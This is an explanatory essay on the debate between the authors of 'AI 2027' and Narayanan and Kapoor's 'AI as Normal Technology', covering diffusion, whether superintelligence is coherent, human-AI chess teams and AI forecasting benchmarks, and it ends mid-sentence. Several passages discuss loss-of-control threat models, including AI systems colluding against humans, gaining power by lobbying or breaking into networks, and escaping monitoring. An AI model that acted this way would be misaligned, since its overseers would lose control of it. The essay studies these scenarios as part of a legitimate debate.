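# How short-timeline forecasters answer the claim that AI is a normal technology

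## The two essays and the exchange between their authors

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to take over AI research, repeatedly build better successors, and within a few years reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Others class AI with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that took decades to spread through almost every part of the economy because habits, firms and laws change slowly. The comparison with electricity is the core of the normal-technology thesis, which two Princeton computer scientists set out in an April 2025 essay. Their most persistent critics are short-timeline forecasters, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. A group of these forecasters had published a scenario, *AI 2027*, two weeks before the essay, and readers have treated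 the two texts as a pair ever since.

### What each essay claims

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, the Californian group that produced the scenario. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft in a livelier style. The body of *AI 2027* is a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its systems above all to speed up AI research. By early 2026 in the story, the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. By January 2027 the newest system triples the pace they would have without such help, and during that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's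 job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The forecasters considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and thought that year's advances could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both teams from November 2025, gives the median dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything humans can, equally well but faster and cheaper. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario appeared, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the statement.

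Later that April, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan, a professor, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is minor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but deny that this will quickly lead to economic upheaval or a loss of human control. They argue that transformation will take decades, that superintelligence as usually conceived is an incoherent idea, and that a growing share of human jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI. They think regulation, monitoring and sound engineering can contain accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI whose aims differ from what its makers intend). They therefore want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb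 shocks whatever their source, and to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their analysis excludes military AI. They present their position as a worldview and as their median expectation, attach no probabilities to it, and do not try to answer every counterargument. Critics have therefore had to reconstruct parts of the position themselves, which has shaped the later exchange.

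### From methods to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on a causal chain. Researchers first invent a new technique or model, such as a large language model. Developers then build applications that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it may require new organisational structures, norms and laws. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. The next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers.

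Every stage has its own speed limit, set by something outside the AI system. Work on methods can stall because hardware is lacking, or because researchers crowd around one popular idea and neglect the rest. Application builders face a gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Much of the knowledge they need is held inside organisations and has never been written down, so each industry may have to go through its own trial and error. Users must change their routines and learn where a product fails. Some changes are beyond any single user's control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems with leaving it that way have become apparent.

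If the chain is right, a laboratory breakthrough does not immediately change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages move at their own pace. Those stages also form a loop in which firms learn what a product lacks by using it, developers revise it, and more firms adopt it. This loop ran for several decades with electricity, computers and the internet. The chain also matters for safety, because if benefits and harms arise mostly when people use AI, companies, regulators and lawmakers have many chances to intervene after a model exists.

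The speed of AI deployment fits the historical pattern badly. A company can now make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, whereas early internet users had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* grants that instant deployment has removed a real bottleneck and has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but it argues that people still have to change how they work, which remains slow.

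Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" in three senses: a description of current AI as a tool, a prediction that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and a prescription that people should treat it as something they can and should keep under control, without drastic policy measures. A reader can accept one of these and reject another. The *AI 2027* authors agree in the joint statement that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, so evidence that today's systems spread gradually does little to weaken their position. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the prediction. The prescription complicates any test of that prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They add that their economic and safety arguments share few premises, so someone can coherently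 believe the first and doubt the second.

### The debates and Alexander's reply

Members of the two teams argued in person before anyone wrote a long rebuttal. Lifland debated Kapoor, and Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately. All three debates preceded Alexander's essay, which refers readers to them. In the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan also discussed with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, whether that progress has a speed limit and how anyone would know. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor counted eight to ten such moderated conversations over the past year. They prefer the format to written rebuttals because each side can ask the other what it means. By their account, it has produced at least one concession, when Kokotajlo agreed in a podcast discussion that the predictions about society in his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, unlike those about the technology,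 had mostly pointed the wrong way.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) compared the two essays in June, and The New Yorker ran a similar comparison.

The fullest written answer is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the summer of 2025. It speaks for the team as "we", but Narayanan and Kapoor name Scott Alexander as its author. He began it two days after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" in July, and the Princeton authors responded on 9 September. Alexander attributes six theses to them and argues against each:

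1. Advanced AI, once it exists, will spread slowly.
2. Strict speed limits hold back AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
4. Control (limits, monitoring and audits from outside) is enough to mitigate the risk, even without alignment, which means making an AI system's own aims match what its developers or users intend.
5. Policymakers can mark off a category of "speculative" risks, whose true probability may be zero, and give it low priority.
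6. Society need not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate.

Most of the list is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "speed limit" themselves, and they write in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The claims about speculative and distant risks depend more on Alexander's interpretation. He concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend neglecting speculative risks in the essay. For the distant risks, he relies on a passage in which they decline to describe what comes after the world of advanced AI they foresee, and he guesses how many decades away they would put it. He is also friendlier than the list suggests. He calls his opponents "maybe 75% allies" because the two teams agree on transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

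Alexander opens his essay with what he calls the biggest disagreement, separate from the list. He expects that in the next two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. The resulting models would be so capable that present arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. He does not defend this forecast at length in the essay, but refers readers to the AI Futures Project's separate timelines and takeoff forecasts for the dates and the size of the jump. He calls the team's entire body of work its strongest response. Much of the essay's persuasiveness depends on those forecasts.

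Alexander explains why the loop would bypass the chain from methods to diffusion. In his account, the early users who matter are the AI companies. They face little regulation, they know the tools better than anyone, and little stops them from using a new model the day it is ready. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not delay that process. He argues that once a company has superintelligence, it can use it to tackle the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

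### "Mostly talks past us"

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander's essay point by point. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it "mostly talks past us" and that the cruxes he identifies are "quite different" from their own. Their main example is recursive self-improvement, which they had barely discussed because they do not think it leads to superintelligence. In their view, the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so no improvement in its technical design can remove them. They make a similar complaint about his treatment of human ability. Alexander argues that evolution gave humans no reason to be near the limits of possible skill, but they had attributed human ability to tools and knowledge, including AI, and had set biology aside.

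Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is partly fair on biology. It is weaker on self-improvement, where Alexander had answered their argument directly by claiming that a sufficiently capable AI could remove the external obstacles. They reply that it could not, and neither side offers much proof. Narayanan and Kapoor concede more in a footnote than in their main text, admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong and is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. This makes self-improvement much closer to a crux than their complaint implies.

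In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the Princeton essay as one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, found that it fitted much of the evidence: three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked easy to automate. He then asked what would follow if the essay were wrong, and first considered AI that builds better AI.

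Olivia Helens objects on different grounds in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response from the same year. She allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion but argues that this has no bearing on whether AI is normal. In her view, earlier technologies complemented human thinking, whereas AI emulates it, so even a slow transformation can be unlike any before it. When she reposted the piece on the forum LessWrong, she explained that she had read Alexander's essay only after publishing her own, and she listed what she thought she had added, chiefly the danger of engineered pathogens, the history of computer chess, and newer evidence on forecasting and persuasion. Her central objection does not fully address Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. They claim only that society should treat AI as it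 treats other powerful general-purpose technologies. Helens thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, though for different reasons, which narrows their practical disagreement.

Narayanan has since made the exception for self-improvement part of his statement of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as one way it might. Ten months earlier, the exception had been in a footnote. He still maintained that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, so he keeps the claim about external limits.

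Narayanan and Kapoor have also begun to gather evidence on the point that Alexander considers decisive. An August 2026 essay listed on their website argues, from early evidence in two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. A June essay on the same list argues that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and will not. According to the same page, they are expanding the original essay into a book. In September 2025 they planned to finish the manuscript in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

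## Is superintelligence an incoherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the endpoint of Alexander's self-improvement loop is coherent. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects on three grounds to a popular kind of chart that compares species along a spectrum of intelligence to suggest that AI could end up unfathomably far above humans.

The chart assumes that intelligence can be measured on a one-dimensional scale. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that it can't, and that intelligence is not well defined, especially when comparing species.

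Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the objection that the debate should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. The worry about AI then has two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing, they want to block the first step by keeping dangerous amounts of power away from AI systems. They say people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about doing that and put their effort into alignment instead.

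"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the idea of a contest between humans and AI, because people will have AI too. It argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help, since humans are special in their ability to use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. If AI never becomes much more capable than people who work with it, the paper argues, it will be far easier to control.

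### Why no machine can be larger than a person

Alexander's favourite reply is an April Fools' paper. In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, give seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human, each imitating a common argument against superintelligence with size in place of intelligence. In a footnote, they concede that some existing systems, such as lamp posts, exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

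One of the arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. A supersized machine must have crossed some threshold, but nobody has said which. It could be the height, volume or weight of an average human, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines have not chosen one. Any future machine will therefore be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, as machines are today, and the prediction is too confused even to be wrong.

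The last step is mistaken, because having many measures that sometimes disagree doesn't mean they always disagree. The AI Futures Project essay adds its own hard cases for comparing size, such as a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, but points out that a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who refused to say so would make bad predictions about Mozart and the shrew.

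Suppose each agent has a list of scores, one for each task. Agent *a* dominates agent *b* if *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* on every task *i* and *a* scores strictly higher on at least one. This rule ranks some pairs of agents and leaves others unranked, without combining the scores into a single number. Superintelligence can be defined in a similar way. In a debate with Narayanan, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), Kokotajlo defined it as an AI agent that is better than the best people at all the mental work that matters, and added that a slight lead on each task would be enough. This definition does not require a spectrum of intelligence, so the objection about one-dimensional scales does not apply to it.

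The definition requires a way to tell who is better at each task. In the same debate, Narayanan noted that people find it hard to agree on what good writing is. Where no agreed standard exists, there may be no clear answer to whether an AI is better than the best humans. This is a real difficulty for some tasks, but it is a much narrower objection than the claim that the whole idea is incoherent.

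A single scale may also be more workable than the essay suggests. In a footnote, Alexander mentions the "positive manifold", the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He thinks something similar may hold across tests of language models. Helens likewise argues that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow comparisons, since the dimensions may correlate. The more they correlate, the more one number can summarise, even when neither of two agents is better on every dimension.

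A sympathetic reader pointed out beneath Alexander's essay that the comparison with size has a drawback for him, because ships and lorries did not keep growing exponentially. The aircraft carrier *Nimitz* is bigger than the *Titanic*, but not vastly bigger. So the parody makes it reasonable to talk about machines that exceed humans, but gives no reason to expect them to exceed humans by much. The reader thought Alexander would do better to show that AI improves in a different way from machines and athletes.

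### Capability and power

The parody does little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. Someone can agree that a machine is more intelligent than any human and still hold that tools, institutions and permissions decide what it can do. Alexander quotes the passage on power, but his reply is about whether intelligence can be compared.

Alexander had addressed the point more directly in a podcast interview about *AI 2027*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who credits human success to knowledge accumulated over generations and much less to individual brainpower. For example, clever European explorers could starve in Australia while surrounded by food, because they lacked what Aboriginal people had learned. Alexander replied that the comparison was unfair, since one side had a head start of some 50,000 years. A team of ethnobotanists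 with modern technology could work out which Australian plants are safe to eat in far less time than that. He expects that a superintelligence would likewise catch up with accumulated human knowledge, because it would learn more from each example, think faster, and divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies.

The example supports both sides. The ethnobotanists are quick partly because they are clever and partly because they arrive with the technology of an industrial civilisation, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say human power consists of. Alexander's stronger point is that people who share the same culture and tools still differ in intelligence, and the more intelligent ones can do things that others cannot. Helens asks where the tools came from, if not from intelligence. She accepts Patel's observation that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but notes that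 they hire clever people, and concludes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power.

In the Bankless debate, one of the hosts used "power" in a second sense. The host summed up Narayanan's view as a distinction between an AI system's capability and its power, meaning the permissions that people grant it. People could refuse to let AI systems own wealth, hold legal rights or lobby governments. Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separable in principle, but he predicted that superintelligent systems would get both in practice, because a company that had them would tell its government that China was about to deploy its own, and the government would give in. He stressed that this was a forecast about politics, not technology.

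Narayanan did not dispute that companies would lobby for such things, but he said the public could stop them, and that banks, hospitals, schools and government agencies would set most of the limits when they decided how to use AI. If AI ends up with its own legal authority and in charge of factories, he said, "we've already lost", whether or not a catastrophe follows. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that a civilisation forced to rely on alignment has already taken a great risk. They differed on when people could still step in. Kokotajlo thought the time to intervene was before anyone had built an army of superintelligences, and that intervening would be basically hopeless by the spring of 2028 in his scenario.

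Earlier in the debate, Kokotajlo had compared AI to a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. They would match humanity in number after about thirteen doublings, or six and a half years. Narayanan replied that all of this "is a choice", since nobody has to let large groups of AI systems run unsupervised or give them resources. He also objected to the picture of humans on one side and AI on the other because it assumes that all the AI systems would collude, whereas people could use some of them to guard against others.

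In the essay, power means the ability to change one's environment, while in the debate it means something people grant. The two often coincide, since a system without a bank account cannot buy a factory. But a burglar changes his surroundings without permission, and so does a hacker who breaks into a network. If capability includes skill at gaining access, then withholding permission limits power only to the extent that security measures work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on the practical claim that organisations can and will keep control of what AI systems are allowed to do. The supersized-machines paper offers no evidence for or against that claim.

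### People with AI against AI alone

Another joke in the paper does bear on the comparison between AI and people who use it. Garfinkel and colleagues observe that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. They conclude that machines can only supplement human largeness, and that it is senseless to imagine a machine larger than a human. In a footnote, they suggest that serious researchers should study ways to attach machines to the body, and they recommend existing work on stilts. In a related argument, they say humans have "universal largeness" because anyone can stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater.

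The premise about the human and the machine together is true, but the conclusion does not follow. Write V(A) for how well an AI system performs a task alone and V(H+A) for how well a person performs it with the system's help. A person who knows when to defer can always do what the system recommends, so V(H+A) ≥ V(A). This inequality would hold even for a system that outperformed every human at everything. Helens makes the same complaint when she calls the claim "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI automatically counts as an improvement on the human side. The informative quantity is the difference, V(H+A) − V(A), which measures what the person contributes. It can be large, zero, or, if the person overrules good advice, negative.

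Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite commit the fallacy in the joke. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that advances in AI would raise the performance of both sides in their comparison. They choose this comparison because people will have AI, so it is the one that matters for who holds power. That is a sensible reason, but their argument about control needs more than the inequality. A person who contributes nothing and simply passes on what the system recommends is no check on the system. The check then has to come from some limit on what the system may do or from another AI system that people have reason to trust.

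Chess is the clearest case in which the human contribution shrank to nothing. In Helens's account, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beat them all. He beat IBM's Deep Blue by four games to two in 1996 and lost the rematch the following year. He then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, and from 1998 until at least 2017 he argued that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. But Helens says the human became useless "sometime around 2013". If her approximate date is right, human partners remained useful for about sixteen years after a machine beat the world champion. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date but concede that in a chess team the human "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

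They regard chess as an exception, because they think machines win there through speed. Few real tasks, in their view, call for fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where one does, as in the control of a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep charge of the whole. Narayanan told Kokotajlo that most tasks are like writing, where what holds people back is knowledge of the world and the nature of the task, and more computation would not help much. (Whether human skill is already near its limit in forecasting and persuasion is a separate question.)

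Helens regards chess as a preview, comparing the claim that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone to Kasparov's claim about centaurs, teams of a human and a chess program. She also cites two fields where speed was not the obstacle. She says humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. In mathematics, recent systems have produced new proofs for problems that people had worked on for years, and one OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

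These examples weaken the idea that AI overtakes people only where speed is decisive. But they compare AI with people who lack it, whereas in chess a person *with* the engine does no better than the engine alone. Biologists who use AlphaFold to choose their next experiment are still adding something, and Narayanan and Kapoor would count the program as an increase in human ability. To show that chess is a preview of other fields, Helens would need cases outside games in which the human partner no longer adds anything.

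Narayanan told Kokotajlo that most sectors have inherent limits that would hold back even an army of AI systems, but he made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem", and perhaps for purely robotic tasks. That description would put AI research on the same side of his division as chess. Short-timeline forecasts depend on AI mastering this task more than any other. His description is open to question, because research also depends on judgement about what to try and on experiments that take time and hardware. But a reader who accepts it has little reason to expect human researchers to remain useful partners indefinitely.

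Management may be another candidate. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could hand most or all of a company's big decisions. The post questions how such technology could be called normal. The executive would be in much the same position as the human in a human-AI chess team, except that he could still dismiss the system or refuse its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power helps them most here, because a person can hold authority without contributing any skill, as the owner of a firm often does with expert employees. But the distinction leaves open how well someone can use authority over decisions he can no longer judge.

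### How much depends on the idea

Alexander says he is not sure that any of this is a crux, because his opponents end up agreeing that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing. Their original essay supports him by calling it irrelevant whether rising capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published five months later, gives the question more weight. It lists among the basic premises of their work that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and both their economic and safety arguments start from that premise.

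The claims that superintelligence is incoherent and that it is impossible need different evidence. The charge of incoherence fits superintelligence defined as a point far along a single line of intelligence. Against Kokotajlo's definition, the only remaining objection is that superintelligence is impossible, which is a prediction about what machines will be able to do. In the debate, Narayanan put it more cautiously, saying he was sceptical that superintelligence would ever exist "for some definitions". He also accepted Kokotajlo's summary of his position, which was that superintelligence will not arrive soon and would not transform the economy very quickly if it did, with no claim that the idea is meaningless.

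By November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to use a closely related idea, strong AGI, in the joint statement in Asterisk, which also calls it "humans in the cloud". They agreed that if anyone developed and deployed it within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. They added their own qualification that any form of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. On this view a laboratory cannot produce strong AGI by making a model larger, because the system has to acquire its abilities through a feedback loop with the real world, which takes time. They also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. These claims are about speed and particular jobs, and events could prove them wrong.

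Alexander writes that even if true superintelligence is impossible, people would still face beings as capable as the brightest humans, which run many times faster and which anyone with the hardware could mass-produce. Helens asks readers to picture a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed. Both scenarios require AI to surpass the best humans only in speed and number.

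Narayanan disputes how much the speed and number of AI copies would achieve. He told Kokotajlo that a surgeon who works faster than her colleagues does not speed up the whole hospital by the same factor, because everything else there takes as long as before. Kokotajlo agreed that extra copies bring sharply diminishing returns. But he still thought that a large number of systems even slightly better than the best humans would need about a year to automate the economy fully, while Narayanan expects change over decades.

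## Can AI forecast world events better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor drew a testable prediction from their view that chess is an exception. They chose two skills at which others expect AI to excel, persuasion and forecasting. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly against teams of people, and especially if the teams have simple automated tools. They argue that such events are partly random, so even the best forecaster will have some error. They call this minimum the irreducible error and think trained people are already close to it.

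They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) So if an AI system beat people only through better calibration, the prediction might still hold, depending on how one reads "meaningfully".

### The floor under a forecaster's error

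Researchers often grade forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score. The score on one question is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The overall score is the mean over all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Now suppose the event has a true chance *p*. It happens with probability *p*, which gives a score of (1 − *f*)², and otherwise the score is *f*². The expected score is

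*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The last term disappears when the forecaster says exactly *p*. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error, which is 0.16 at *p* = 0.8. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected error of 0.17, so misjudging the probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

Luck can easily hide a gap of that size. If the event happens, the perfect forecaster scores 0.04 and her rival 0.09. If it doesn't, which is the case one time in five, the perfect forecaster scores 0.64 and the rival does better with 0.49. The gap averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error of the average over *n* independent questions is 0.08/√*n*. It takes 256 questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, roughly the usual bar for statistical significance, and about 500 for an 80% chance of detecting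 it.

Nobody can observe *p* for a one-time election, so nobody can look up where the floor is. If people and AI score equally well, both may be at the floor or the same distance above it. A clear win for AI would show that people had room to improve. Weather is unusual in having a known forecasting horizon, which politics lacks. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random about 15 days out.

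### Records that keep falling

Alexander agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. In the AI Futures Project essay, he argues that there is no single human level because talent is long-tailed. The best performer in a city of a million will surpass the best in a village of 100, and the best in the world will surpass both. Better methods raise the record further. He can't say whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. He compares the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light.

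Alexander thinks the history of forecasting follows the same pattern. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it seriously around 1985 and eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed ways to weight people's forecasts so that the crowd beat its individual members, and software such as Squiggle made it easier to build probabilistic models. Narayanan and Kapoor put the limit of forecasting ability at teams with simple tools. Alexander suspects they would have put it at professional pundits in 1980, at single superforecasters in 2010, and at unaided teams of superforecasters in 2020.

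People differ greatly in how well they forecast. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

But records can keep falling even when they are close to their limit. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay gave the example of runners who take four seconds off the mile record in one generation and two in the next. If each gain is half the one before, the record keeps falling forever, but the total improvement never exceeds eight seconds. Forecasting scores have to level off in a similar way, because no one can stay below the floor in the long run. The best forecasters' scores may therefore be close together even if talent is long-tailed.

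Alexander partly accepts this. He says his opponents chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. In a footnote to his claim that evolution gave humans no reason to reach the maximum, he adds, "Though they might have!" He writes that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that they could lie anywhere, including exactly where people are now. He still objects that Narayanan and Kapoor give little evidence for putting the limit there. That is fair, since they offer their claim as a hypothesis and do not estimate how far the best teams are from the limit.

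### Can a moving limit be tested?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the irreducible error was fixed. Better polls lower it, and training helps people use the extra data. Some of that training may come from research done with AI. They attribute human ability to tools and knowledge rather than biology, so they think Alexander's progression from pundits to aided teams illustrates their thesis.

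The formula supports their point about data. Suppose forecasters know only that candidates in a certain position win 80% of the time, which puts the floor at 0.16. A new poll then lets forecasters split those candidates into two equal groups, with win chances of 95% and 65%. The average floor falls to about 0.14, even though nobody has become better at judging evidence.

The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about computation. They think forecasting, unlike chess, requires fairly simple calculations, so trained experts with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the available data.

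How testable this prediction is depends on which tools the human team may use. If the team may consult the best AI forecaster, it can copy that forecaster's answers, which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. The original wording, "simple automated tools," is stricter. It describes a polling average or a spreadsheet much better than it describes an AI agent that reads two hundred sources. On that reading the prediction could fail, although Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how large an AI lead would be meaningful.

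*Tetlock Among the Machines*, an August 2026 post in the newsletter Telling the Future, gives a reason to doubt the claim about computation. Its author, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results on the website of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI has less need of such shortcuts. If so, speed helps in forecasting by allowing far more reading, even though the arithmetic is easy. The author has an interest in Preseen's success, but also lists faults in AI forecasters, including overconfidence and trouble opening some web pages.

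### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The benchmark adjusts the Brier score for difficulty and converts it to a scale on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 50% is an uninformed guess.

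In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap in accuracy at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but that does not prove there is no difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

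Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers these questions closer to a test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about unusual events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary rankings. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had warned about such early leads in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Four DeepMind models were ahead in March, but only one still was in April. On market questions that spring, the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, an error roughly 50% larger.

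ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this sets improving machines against a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The parity claim is provisional until people and machines answer the same questions at the same time.

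The market questions have a further weakness, because forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone improved on it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but both could have done about as well by repeating the price, so their near tie is little evidence of their own judgement. The finding gives Narayanan and Kapoor some indirect support, since a price that hundreds of forecasters cannot improve on may well be close to the best achievable accuracy. However, the price no longer reflects only human judgement, because AI systems now bet on these markets too.

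### Ten professionals against ten bots

The closest match to the prediction is a series of Metaculus tournaments between bots built around language models and Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the platform. When Metaculus launched FutureEval, its current benchmark for AI forecasters, it projected that AI would surpass the Pros by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. They had three days for each and worked as a trained team, since they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had an hour and a half for each and could not see the Pros' answers. To form the bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not influence the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median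 for yes-or-no questions.

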